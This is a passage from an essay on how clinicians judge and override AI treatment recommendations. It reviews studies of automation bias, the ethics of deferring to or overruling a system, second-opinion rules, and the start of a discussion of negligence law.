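The physicians were not good at deciding when to accept a recommendation outright. They chose the exact plan the model recommended 8.0 percent of the time without advice and 26.8 percent of the time with it, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. They showed better judgement when they changed the plan. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels. When the advice was poor, the share of physicians choosing a plan one step away from it rose from 25.5 percent without advice to 38.8 percent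 with it, while for good advice that share fell from 48.7 to 21.3 percent. With poor advice, the neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

The likely explanation is that an unexpected recommendation made physicians think again. Seven wrote that it had, and one felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Dr. Parker also reconsiders when PE-TER's advice leads her from no drug to a short course. But adjusting the advice works only if a better treatment is similar to the recommended one. A smaller dose of bevacizumab, for example, would still have been wrong for the man with severe bleeding.

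The form of the advice also mattered. Sivaraman and colleagues showed another group of physicians a list of treatments to avoid. This group made an optimal choice only 42.9 percent of the time, significantly less often than the group given a single recommendation. Physicians tended to avoid good treatments that were wrongly listed, so a false warning can do harm even if it does not tell the doctor what to prescribe.

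### Recognising a dangerous dose

Clinicians do much better when the advice is extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, and then saw a recommendation the researchers had invented. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

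The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract gives 92 percent, which includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse followed a script to try to change their minds, only 5 percent of attempts succeeded.

They would also have stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, since several doses can be safe for the same patient and a doctor may prefer a different one. But if a system's advice is usually better than the doctor's own plan, refusing nearly a third of it can leave some patients with worse treatment.

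The 83 percent is probably close to the best doctors can do. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have made the errors easier to catch. The physicians also had no time pressure, had already chosen their own dose, and knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively on patients. Even so, how far they moved their dose towards the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a doctor who rejects a dangerous dose may still be influenced by it.

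Eye-tracking glasses gave some indication of how physicians spotted the errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 physicians and counted an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. According to Festor and colleagues, physicians did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often after seeing unsafe advice.

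This suggests that the dose by itself looked wrong to them. A full dose of anticoagulant does not look wrong to Dr. Parker, because it is the usual treatment for a lung clot. If it is wrong for her patient, the reason is in the patient's record, which the physicians in the simulation did not recheck.

### When the wrong treatment follows from a wrong diagnosis

Clinicians find it harder to reject wrong advice when it looks ordinary. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. An AI estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each of which had one standard treatment. For the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent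 of the time without its estimates and 50 percent of the time with them.

The study measures treatment decisions, but the error starts with the AI's diagnosis. A clinician who gives antibiotics because the AI wrongly reported pneumonia has accepted a wrong diagnosis and chosen a treatment that fits it. The study is therefore strong evidence of automation bias but only indirect evidence about Dr. Parker's situation.

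The researchers also tried hiding the estimates most likely to mislead and telling clinicians that the model was leaving the decision to them. Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left more patients who needed treatment untreated. They may have read the missing estimate as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The researchers had found which estimates were wrong by checking them against the known diagnoses, which a working hospital could not do.

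### Working with language models

Trials of language models usually measure whether the advice helped doctors overall, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases on patient management. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 made little difference in a separate trial on diagnosis with 50 physicians, where median scores were 76 percent with it and 74 percent without.

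In a smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians worked through 200 scenarios with an AI's help. Their plans moved to a higher quality level in 25.5 percent of scenarios and a lower one in 3.0 percent. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0 percent and dropped a required diagnostic test in 3.5 percent.

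In one scenario, the AI recommended levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it, and the physician declined the drug. In other cases, physicians accepted the AI's suggestions for tests and safety checks. A partial override requires this kind of selection, but a single example does not show how often physicians manage it. The AI helped mainly by filling gaps, since most of the physicians' own shortcomings were omissions, and filling a gap is easier than recognising that a confident recommendation is wrong.

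Doctors can also catch facts that a model has made up. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant made-up facts in 6.5 percent of the responses from Google's AMIE. Many were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and AMIE corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about them. The cardiologists usually caught such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. But the 6.5 percent includes only what the cardiologists reported, so it leaves out any made-up facts they missed.

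### Indirect evidence from diagnosis

Most experiments with wrong advice concern diagnosis. They are only indirect evidence about treatment, where a wrong answer is harder to recognise.

The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong.

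Clinicians may also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 photographs of eardrums, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI that diagnosed 95 of them correctly. The AI contradicted the clinician's first diagnosis in 499 cases. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 95.9 percent of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or 31.7 percent.

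That low figure makes the clinicians look worse at spotting errors than they were. They accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI in 16 cases and correctly rejected one in 33, so they rejected at least 33 of 49 wrong recommendations, or about two-thirds. They also rejected at most 71 of 450 right ones, or about 16 percent. They rejected wrong recommendations at a much higher rate, but right recommendations were so much more common that mistaken rejections still outnumbered correct ones.

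The doctors would still have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's diagnosis. Their final diagnosis was right in 83 percent of the 499 conflicts, while the AI's was right in 87 to 90 percent. All the AI's mistakes came from five photographs, so other images might have given a different result. A doctor also cannot apply this finding to a system without knowing its accuracy in this kind of case.

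Whether doctors see the advice before making their own judgment may explain part of the difference between these studies. In the sepsis simulation, physicians had to choose a dose before they saw the advice, and they caught most unsafe doses. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed physicians chest X-rays and advice together, and found that many followed wrong advice. They suggest that early advice can lead doctors to look for findings that confirm it. But extreme doses are also easier to recognise than a subtle mistake about an X-ray, so the comparison does not prove that the order matters.

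Gaube and colleagues also told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though all of it came from human experts. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labeled as AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. A doctor who says she distrusts the software may therefore follow it as much as other doctors do.

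### Experts and novices

Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but less than one might hope. In the oesophagus study in the table, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI.

| How clinicians did when the advice was wrong | Less experienced | More experienced |
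|---|---|---|
| Rated the mammogram correctly (Dratsch and colleagues) | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Rejected all the wrong advice about X-rays (Gaube and colleagues) | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Kept a correct judgement of the oesophagus (Roser and colleagues) | 71% | 72% |

The less experienced group in the X-ray study were doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who read such images less often than radiologists. Of these doctors, 41.7 percent gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, as did 27.5 percent of the radiologists. Each participant received wrong advice only twice. The study also had no group without advice, so some participants might have missed the same findings on their own.

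Experts can also be less likely to accept a correction. Based on Roser and colleagues' counts, when the AI was right and the endoscopist was wrong at first, non-experts changed to the right answer in 38 percent of cases and experts in 28 percent. The study had only four experts, so the gap may not hold up in a larger group. Overall, the endoscopists ended up with a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in 16 percent of all decisions. When researchers asked why they had disregarded the AI, the endoscopists often could not name a specific reason and said that it "did not feel right".

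In the ear study, the groups differed in how well they judged when to reject the AI. When they rejected its diagnosis, junior residents were right 16.7 percent of the time, senior residents 46.7 percent, and professors 42.3 percent. Even the professors were wrong more often than right, though they rejected the AI only 26 times.

In the sepsis simulation, junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe doses at similar rates, but the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the seniors. A less experienced doctor can therefore make up for some of her inexperience by asking a colleague, if one is available.

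In the antidepressant study, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those who were not familiar with it at all. Jacobs and colleagues found that familiarity went with greater confidence and slightly lower accuracy. The clinicians most familiar with machine learning were less prone to automation bias, but they appear to have rejected advice in general, whether it was right or wrong.

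### Do explanations help?

An explanation could help a doctor reject bad advice by exposing the mistake behind it. If PE-TER showed "no history of bleeding" as a reason for the full dose, Dr. Parker would see that it had missed something. But experiments offer little evidence that typical explanations work this well.

Jacobs and colleagues tested four versions of their advice. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored 0.298 with no explanation, 0.262 when the display listed the parts of the patient's history that supposedly led to the recommendation, and 0.327 when it listed rules of thumb that doctors use to choose between drugs. Only the version with the patient's history was significantly worse than no advice. This does not prove that the explanation lowered the score, because the differences between the versions were small and the margins of error overlapped.

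The rules of thumb may be more promising because they include reasons to avoid a drug. A list of the patient's features can make a poor recommendation look tailored to the patient without showing whether those features support it. But the experiment was too imprecise to establish that either format is better.

In the eye-tracking study, physicians looked at the explanations about as often when the advice was unsafe as when it was safe. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, and all four explanations appeared at once, so one of them might have helped on its own. Physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was had no relation to how much they looked at it. In the 2023 sepsis study, explanations led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful, but clinicians agreed with it in about 42 percent of decisions whichever version they saw.

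Language models can write out their reasoning, which might give a doctor more to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 radiologists and 20 cases, using diagnoses from GPT-4. This evidence is also indirect, because the radiologists chose diagnoses, not treatments. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains from a diagnosis alone or from a list of five possible diagnoses were smaller and could be due to chance.

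Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list.

| What GPT-4 displayed | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |
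| Five possible diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. They did better because they followed right diagnoses more often, and because the model was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 percent when it did not. When the researchers compared only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit.

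The result for the list is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. PE-TER's menu of four treatments could have the same effect if the best plan for a patient, such as an ultrasound before any decision, is not on it.

These findings agree with *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, which reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation is most likely to help when it contains something the doctor can check against the patient. For example, a doctor can easily check whether there is a bleed, but cannot easily check a score for how much each laboratory value contributed to the advice.

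### What drug alerts show about override rates

Hospitals have far more experience with a simpler kind of decision support, the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may be unsafe for the patient. Doctors who override an alert usually give a drug despite a warning, whereas Dr. Parker wants to withhold a drug despite a recommendation. But researchers have studied how often doctors' overrides of these alerts are appropriate in ordinary practice, which experiments with invented advice cannot show.

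*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts. Reviewers considered 29 to 100 percent of those overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

Whether clinicians are right to override an alert depends largely on the type of alert. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode about 53 percent of them, and reviewers judged about 53 percent of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. Reviewers approved 92 percent of the overrides for allergy alerts but only 12 percent for alerts about kidney function. Recorded allergies are often out of date or trivial, while a kidney warning usually rests on a recent blood test. Dr.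 Parker should therefore be slow to dismiss a warning about her patient's kidneys.

In studies like these, reviewers later judge the overrides from patients' records, using the researchers' criteria. They assess whether an override was justified more than whether it was correct, since they look more at the reasons for it than at what happened to the patient. But a record may omit what the doctor saw or heard, and a reviewer with plenty of time may expect more than a doctor in a busy clinic could have done.

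An override rate alone doesn't show how well a doctor tells wrong advice from right. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and each declines 10, an override rate of 10 percent. The first declines the 10 wrong ones and makes no mistakes. The second declines 10 right ones and accepts all 10 wrong ones, which makes 20 mistakes.

The share of overrides that are correct can also mislead, because it depends on how often the system is wrong. In the sepsis simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and about 59 percent of the recommendations physicians stopped were unsafe. Suppose the same physicians used a system that gave unsafe advice only 5 percent of the time, and again stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 42 unsafe ones and 276 safe ones. Only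 13 percent of their overrides would be correct, even though they would be just as good at recognising unsafe advice.

To judge a doctor's overrides, a hospital needs to know what share of the wrong advice she declined and what share of the right advice she declined. That means checking the recommendations she accepted as well as those she declined. A low override rate could mean that the software is excellent or that doctors have stopped reading its recommendations.

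### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments isolates the case where the same system gives a correct diagnosis and a wrong treatment. The antidepressant and sepsis studies come closest, because the diagnosis was settled and only the treatment was in question. But the clinicians learned the diagnosis from the case description, not from the system.

That difference could make clinicians better or worse at spotting wrong advice. After a system finds a tiny clot on a scan, a doctor may trust its choice of drug too much. But a doctor who no longer has to work out the diagnosis may have more time to check the dose.

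To test whether a system's correct diagnosis makes its treatment errors harder to catch, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same patients and the same treatment advice, some of it right and some wrong. One group would see the system make the correct diagnosis first, and the other would read the same diagnosis in a colleague's note. If the first group followed the wrong advice more often, without a similar increase in how often they followed the right advice, the system's correct diagnosis would have made its treatment errors harder to catch.

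## Who owes reasons when clinician and system disagree?

The experiments give a doctor little reason to assume that she is right when she disagrees with a system. Ethicists have proposed that she follow the system (deference), rely on her right to the final say (overruling), or ask another doctor (second opinion). Pozzi and colleagues, who use these names for the approaches, find fault with all three. Most of this debate concerns diagnosis, but Dr. Parker accepts PE-TER's diagnosis of a clot and disagrees with its choice of drug.

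### Deferring to the better judge

Doctors already defer to people who know more. A doctor who is unsure about an MRI scan accepts a specialist's reading because the specialist is right more often. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making* (2021), Bjerring and Busch argue that doctors have the same duty to defer to a system that outperforms them. They call this duty epistemic because it concerns what the doctor should believe. They accept that her practical know-how may sometimes excuse her from following the system, but argue that she must then justify the exception.

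Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, uses a test from the philosopher Adam Elga to decide whether a system is the better judge. The system passes if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right when it and the clinician disagree. By the earlier figures, PE-TER passes because it is right in 68 percent of its disagreements with Dr. Parker. But it fails if errors in similar cases push its estimated error rate above hers, so the duty to defer depends on the system's record with patients like this one.

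Bjerring and Busch see a drawback to this duty. Hirmiz quotes their example of Mary, who has breast cancer. A system scores removing both breasts much higher than Mary's preferred treatment, Z. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but cannot tell her why Z scored so low, because the system does not show the reason. Mary might accept Z if it slightly lowered her chance of survival, but probably not if something about her tumour meant that it would not work at all. Without knowing the reason, she cannot make an informed choice, so Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who defers to such a system will violate patient-centred care.

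In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently, with similar confidence. They think it would be reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, because developers have probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. But they acknowledge that she will find it hard to judge how much weight to give its answer without knowing how the algorithm reached it.

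Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. This reply is weaker now that all five AI systems in the Polish test have done better than the physicians on both diagnosis and treatment. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that however accurate the system is, the doctor remains responsible and has to explain the decision to the patient. Telling Mary that the software is usually right would not give her the explanation she needs.

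### Does skill at diagnosis carry over to treatment?

A system's accuracy in diagnosis gives its treatment advice almost no authority once the doctor has accepted the diagnosis. If PE-TER is excellent at finding clots, that is a reason to believe the patient has one, and Dr. Parker already does. The disagreement is about how likely the patient is to bleed, how much the drug would help, and how bad a bleed would be compared with another clot. A good diagnostic record might suggest that the developers are competent, but, as in the Polish test, it is only slight evidence that the treatment is right.

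The duty Bjerring and Busch describe would therefore apply to Dr. Parker only if PE-TER were better than she is at choosing treatments. In the original case, PE-TER is about as good as human clinicians, so the duty does not arise.

The argument from several experts is also weaker for treatment. A biopsy can show whether dermatologists were right about a patch of skin, but there is no such test for how to treat a small clot, and the European and American guidelines differ on this. If PE-TER learned from experts on one side, Dr. Parker would be deferring to that side even though equally qualified experts disagree.

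Pozzi and colleagues reject the idea of settling these disputes by authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's opinion is a reason to disregard other evidence, and they think neither doctors nor systems should have that kind of authority. But a doctor can give a system's advice great weight without disregarding other evidence. In the earlier calculation, PE-TER's recommendation changed Dr. Parker's estimate a great deal, and her own evidence still counted.

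### Trusting a system nobody can explain

A doctor may have good reason to trust a system even if nobody can explain how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that reliability can justify believing a system's results. Evidence of reliability includes validation studies, tests of whether small changes to the input disrupt the output, the system's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Doctors similarly prescribe paracetamol because it works, although pharmacologists still debate how.

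Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, object that a system's track record is a general argument and does not settle a particular disagreement. This is only partly right, because a record with similar patients gives a probability that the system is right about the next one, and that is often the best evidence available. But the record cannot show whether the system missed something about this patient, and it gives the doctor nothing specific to discuss with the patient.

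Durán and Jongsma argue that a system's reliability can justify believing its result but is not enough to justify acting on it. The doctor still has to consider what would be best for the patient rather than simply follow the system.

This distinction applies to disputed treatments. If PE-TER estimates that 3 in 100 such patients will have another clot without the drug, researchers can check this by following untreated patients. The recommendation to give the full dose also depends on a judgement about how bad a bleed is, which no validation study can confirm. If PE-TER's estimates have a good record, Dr. Parker could therefore be justified in trusting them while declining its recommendation.

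Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2022), in *Responsibility beyond design*, think physicians who trust an opaque system should also know what range of outputs is reasonable, watch for a decline in the system's accuracy, and be aware that their own skills may decline. A doctor who no longer knows what dose to expect for a patient with kidney disease cannot notice that the recommended dose is unusual.

### The final say

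Most official principles on medical AI leave the decision to a human. Pozzi and colleagues cite the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and the Montreal Declaration, among others, and trace part of the idea to debates about autonomous weapons. The main argument is that someone must be answerable for the decision, and a program cannot be.

Several cardiologists and patients interviewed for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* wanted professionals to check the system's results and overrule them when necessary. Patients based their trust partly on the professional's experience and continued oversight.

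These principles rarely specify when overruling the system is necessary. Pozzi and colleagues worry that a doctor may then override a reliable system simply because she dislikes it. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that comparable cases with medical AI are poorly documented. The closest evidence comes from drug alerts, where reviewers disapproved of most overrides of kidney warnings.

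In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's (2018) version of the principle, a system under meaningful human control should respond to the moral reasons of the people it affects. By that criterion, Dr. Parker would have grounds to override PE-TER if it could not take account of how much her patient fears another bleed. Without such a criterion, her right to the final say means only that she signs the order. It gives her no basis for deciding what to order and no reason she could give the patient.

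### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the physician in charge, she must ask another physician for an opinion. If the system agrees with her, she does not have to do anything more.

The argument starts from how two doctors settle a dispute. Each gives the other's opinion about the same weight as her own, and they exchange reasons until one changes her mind or both see that they need more evidence. A diagnostic system finds correlations and cannot exchange reasons this way. Tools that show which features influenced its output do not solve this, because the doctor has to interpret them and may read her own assumptions into the result. The output is still evidence that she should consider, even though she cannot question the system about it.

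Kempt and Nagel compare disagreement between a clinician and a system to a case in which a doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies before they can discuss it. They think the first doctor should not be allowed to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems too strict. The first doctor could re-examine the case in light of the colleague's diagnosis, adopt it if it holds up, and take responsibility for it herself.

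Since 2022, language models have also made it possible for a doctor to ask a system for its reasons and challenge them. Google's AMIE corrected some of its made-up facts when cardiologists questioned it. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its advice, and a model that changes its answer when challenged may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

As written, the rule would not apply to Dr. Parker, because PE-TER does not contradict her diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to treatment but raise two objections. A second opinion might delay urgent treatment, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment, such as clot-dissolving drugs.

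The delay matters less for this patient than they suggest. Dr. Parker plans to monitor the patient, who is stable, so she can phone a specialist in the meantime. If the specialist favours the drug, she can start it an hour later. A patient whose circulation is collapsing cannot wait for that call, and in a small hospital at night there may be nobody to ask. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule assumes doctors are available. Where none are, they think the need for care can outweigh the worry about responsibility.

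Hirmiz raises a more serious objection. A system is most useful when it detects something doctors miss, but under this rule two doctors who both missed it can outvote the system.

How often this would happen depends on whether the doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose only two treatments are possible, PE-TER is wrong for 5 percent of patients, and each doctor is wrong for 10 percent. If their errors are independent, then among 10,000 patients both doctors will wrongly oppose PE-TER in 95 cases and rightly oppose it in 405. PE-TER is right in 19 percent of these cases, compared with 68 percent when only Dr. Parker has given an opinion. But if the second doctor repeats half of Dr. Parker's mistakes, perhaps because they trained together, both will wrongly oppose PE-TER in 475 cases and rightly oppose it in 425. PE-TER is then right in 53 percent of these cases.

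A second opinion is therefore worth most when the other doctor has different training and forms a view before hearing Dr. Parker's.

Hirmiz proposes a "rule of nudge" instead. The doctor should neither follow the system automatically nor ignore it, and how far she investigates should depend on the stakes. In a dangerous case, she might consult several experts and report the system's advice to researchers, even if the experts all reject it. When the possible harm is minor and reversible and her own plan is unlikely to work, she might try the system's suggestion. The rule is sensible, but she must still judge how seriously to take the advice, which was the original difficulty.

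### Does agreement need reasons too?

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the part of the rule of disagreement that lets a doctor proceed without a second opinion when the system agrees with her. Doctor and system may both be wrong, or may have reached the same answer for unrelated reasons. Jongsma and Sand argue that the doctor needs to justify treating the system's output as confirmation as much as she needs to justify rejecting it. If every disagreement requires a second doctor, then so does every agreement, and the system saves no time. They offer this as a reason to reject the rule.

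Hirmiz replies that we need reasons more when we disagree. If your uncle casually confirms that your parents are your birth parents, you don't ask him for proof, but you would if he denied it. Agreeing for different reasons can also be useful, as when two people choose the same wedding cake, one for its sweetness and the other for its texture.

Dr. Parker has more explaining to do when PE-TER disagrees with her than when it agrees. With the same error rates, two possible treatments and independent errors, she is wrong in 5 of every 860 cases where it agrees with her and 95 of every 140 where it does not. The cake is still a poor comparison, because a couple who both like a cake cannot be wrong about it in the way that a doctor and a system can both be wrong about a drug.

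Jongsma and Sand have a stronger case when the doctor and the system make the same mistakes. If both are wrong for 3 percent of patients, 30 of Dr. Parker's 100 errors occur in cases where PE-TER agrees with her. A rule that applies only to disagreements cannot catch any of these 30. A doctor who sees the system's answer before forming her own may share even more of its mistakes.

Agreement can also make a doctor more confident than she should be. In a study of sepsis displays, Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often became surer of their plan when the AI's information matched it, and one felt reassured to learn that most clinicians had made the same choice. That reassurance is reasonable if the earlier clinicians were right, but the display could not show whether they were. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI in cancer care, warns of a similar mistake in research,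 where studies often score an AI by how often it agrees with a panel of specialists, although the panel may be wrong.

When Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis but not the treatment, she is likely to spend her time on the dispute about the drug and take the clot for granted because PE-TER found it too. But if an expert rereads the scan and finds no clot, that dispute no longer matters.

### Evidence, weight and values

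Pozzi and colleagues think the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause, and they distinguish disagreements about evidence, about the weight of that evidence, and about values.

Dr. Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, for example if PE-TER relied mainly on the scan. If so, she should find out what PE-TER lacked and, if possible, enter the missing facts and run it again. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* describes studies in which specialists overruled an AI's guideline-based treatment advice because of other illnesses, earlier side effects or the patient's wishes, none of which the AI had been told about.

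Dr. Parker and PE-TER may also have the same evidence but weigh it differently. PE-TER may have a record of the earlier bleed but give it little weight. More facts about the patient would not help here, but it might help to compare Dr. Parker's estimate of the bleeding risk with the system's, or with the rate in a study of similar patients.

When the disagreement is about values, the clinician and the system may use the same risk estimates and still recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues point out that PE-TER's full dose and Dr. Parker's monitoring could both be the cautious choice, because the full dose guards against a clot and monitoring guards against a bleed. The choice between them depends on which outcome the patient most wants to avoid, so neither PE-TER nor a second doctor can settle it.

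It is less clear whether the patient should also hear that the software recommended something else. Pozzi and Jongsma raise the question in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* but don't answer it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal article, argues that it is unreasonable to ask patients to choose between a doctor and a system when they are not equipped to assess either. That is a reason not to ask the patient which one to trust, but it doesn't justify leaving the disagreement out. Dr. Parker can explain that there are two defensible treatments, that the hospital's software favours the full dose, and why she does not.

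This approach is the most useful of those discussed here for a disputed treatment, because it tells the doctor what to look for. Its main difficulty is that she may not know which kind of disagreement she has, especially if the screen shows only "full dose". Pozzi and colleagues recognise that identifying the kind becomes harder as a system uses more kinds of data. They also conclude that no standard procedure could cover every disagreement. Their approach is therefore open to their own criticism of the official principles, that the doctor still has to work out for herself when to override.

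They also suggest that a compromise, such as a short course of anticoagulant, may be best. Sometimes it is, but not just because it lies between two opinions. In the earlier illustration, the full dose prevented 2.4 clots and caused 5 bleeds per 100 patients like Dr. Parker's, a net harm of 2.6. If a short course halves both numbers, its net harm is 1.3, which is better than the full dose but worse than monitoring. But if most new clots would form in the first weeks, while the risk of bleeding builds up slowly, a short course might prevent 1.8 clots and cause 1.5 bleeds, making it the best of the three options. Dr. Parker therefore needs evidence about when clots and bleeds occur before choosing a short course.

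### Asking for reasons only when the doctor declines

A hospital that asks doctors to justify only their overrides makes following the system easier than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and she may be liable if the tool was right. If she follows it, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but the specialist has much less to explain.

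Requiring fuller reasons for declining advice than for following it could change a decision. Suppose that wrongly following the advice and wrongly declining it would harm the patient equally. Dr. Parker should then decline whenever she thinks the advice is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. If she also counts the trouble of explaining herself and the fear of blame as a fifth as bad as giving the wrong treatment, she will decline only above 60 percent, so she would follow advice that she thought was 55 percent likely to be wrong. If she had to give equally full reasons for following it, the burden would be the same either way and the threshold would return to 50 percent.

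Junior doctors may feel this pressure most. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried that AI could present wrong conclusions as highly certain, and a surgeon feared that a junior doctor "may not feel able to question it".

This pressure can help when doctors override good advice too readily, as they seem to do with kidney warnings, because having to give a reason may make them stop and check. Requiring a reason is most useful where the system has a strong record on the kind of decision being made. PE-TER may have no such record for subsegmental clots in patients who have bled before, and in that case pressure to comply would mainly protect the doctor.

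Given Jongsma and Sand's point about time, a hospital can't ask for a full written defence of every decision. But it could ask doctors for one sentence about why the treatment suits the patient, whether or not they followed the system, and for more when the stakes are high. "Small clot, stable, bled before, prefers monitoring" takes a few seconds to write. A doctor who accepts the full dose would have to write something similar, and might notice the earlier bleed while writing it.

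In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest designing systems that prompt clinicians to justify their judgements, warn them when important patient data are missing, and indicate when a decision also depends on information only the patient can provide. They add that an overly cautious system can mislead when the evidence is strong.

Developers and hospitals owe reasons too. Dr. Parker can explain why her patient differs from most, but she cannot find out on her own how often PE-TER is wrong for patients with a small clot and an earlier bleed. If the developer has never measured that, she should not have to prove the system unreliable before declining its advice. A patient who understands the risks may refuse the drug without owing anyone a reason.

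## How does the law judge a clinician who declines the treatment?

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to prove four things: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it, the patient suffered harm, and the breach caused that harm. The duty is rarely in dispute, because a doctor owes one to every patient she treats. The patient does not have to prove that the software was right. If Dr. Parker's patient sues, PE-TER's mistake helps Dr. Parker only if it helps show that she did not breach her duty or that a breach did not cause the harm.

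### Breach and causation

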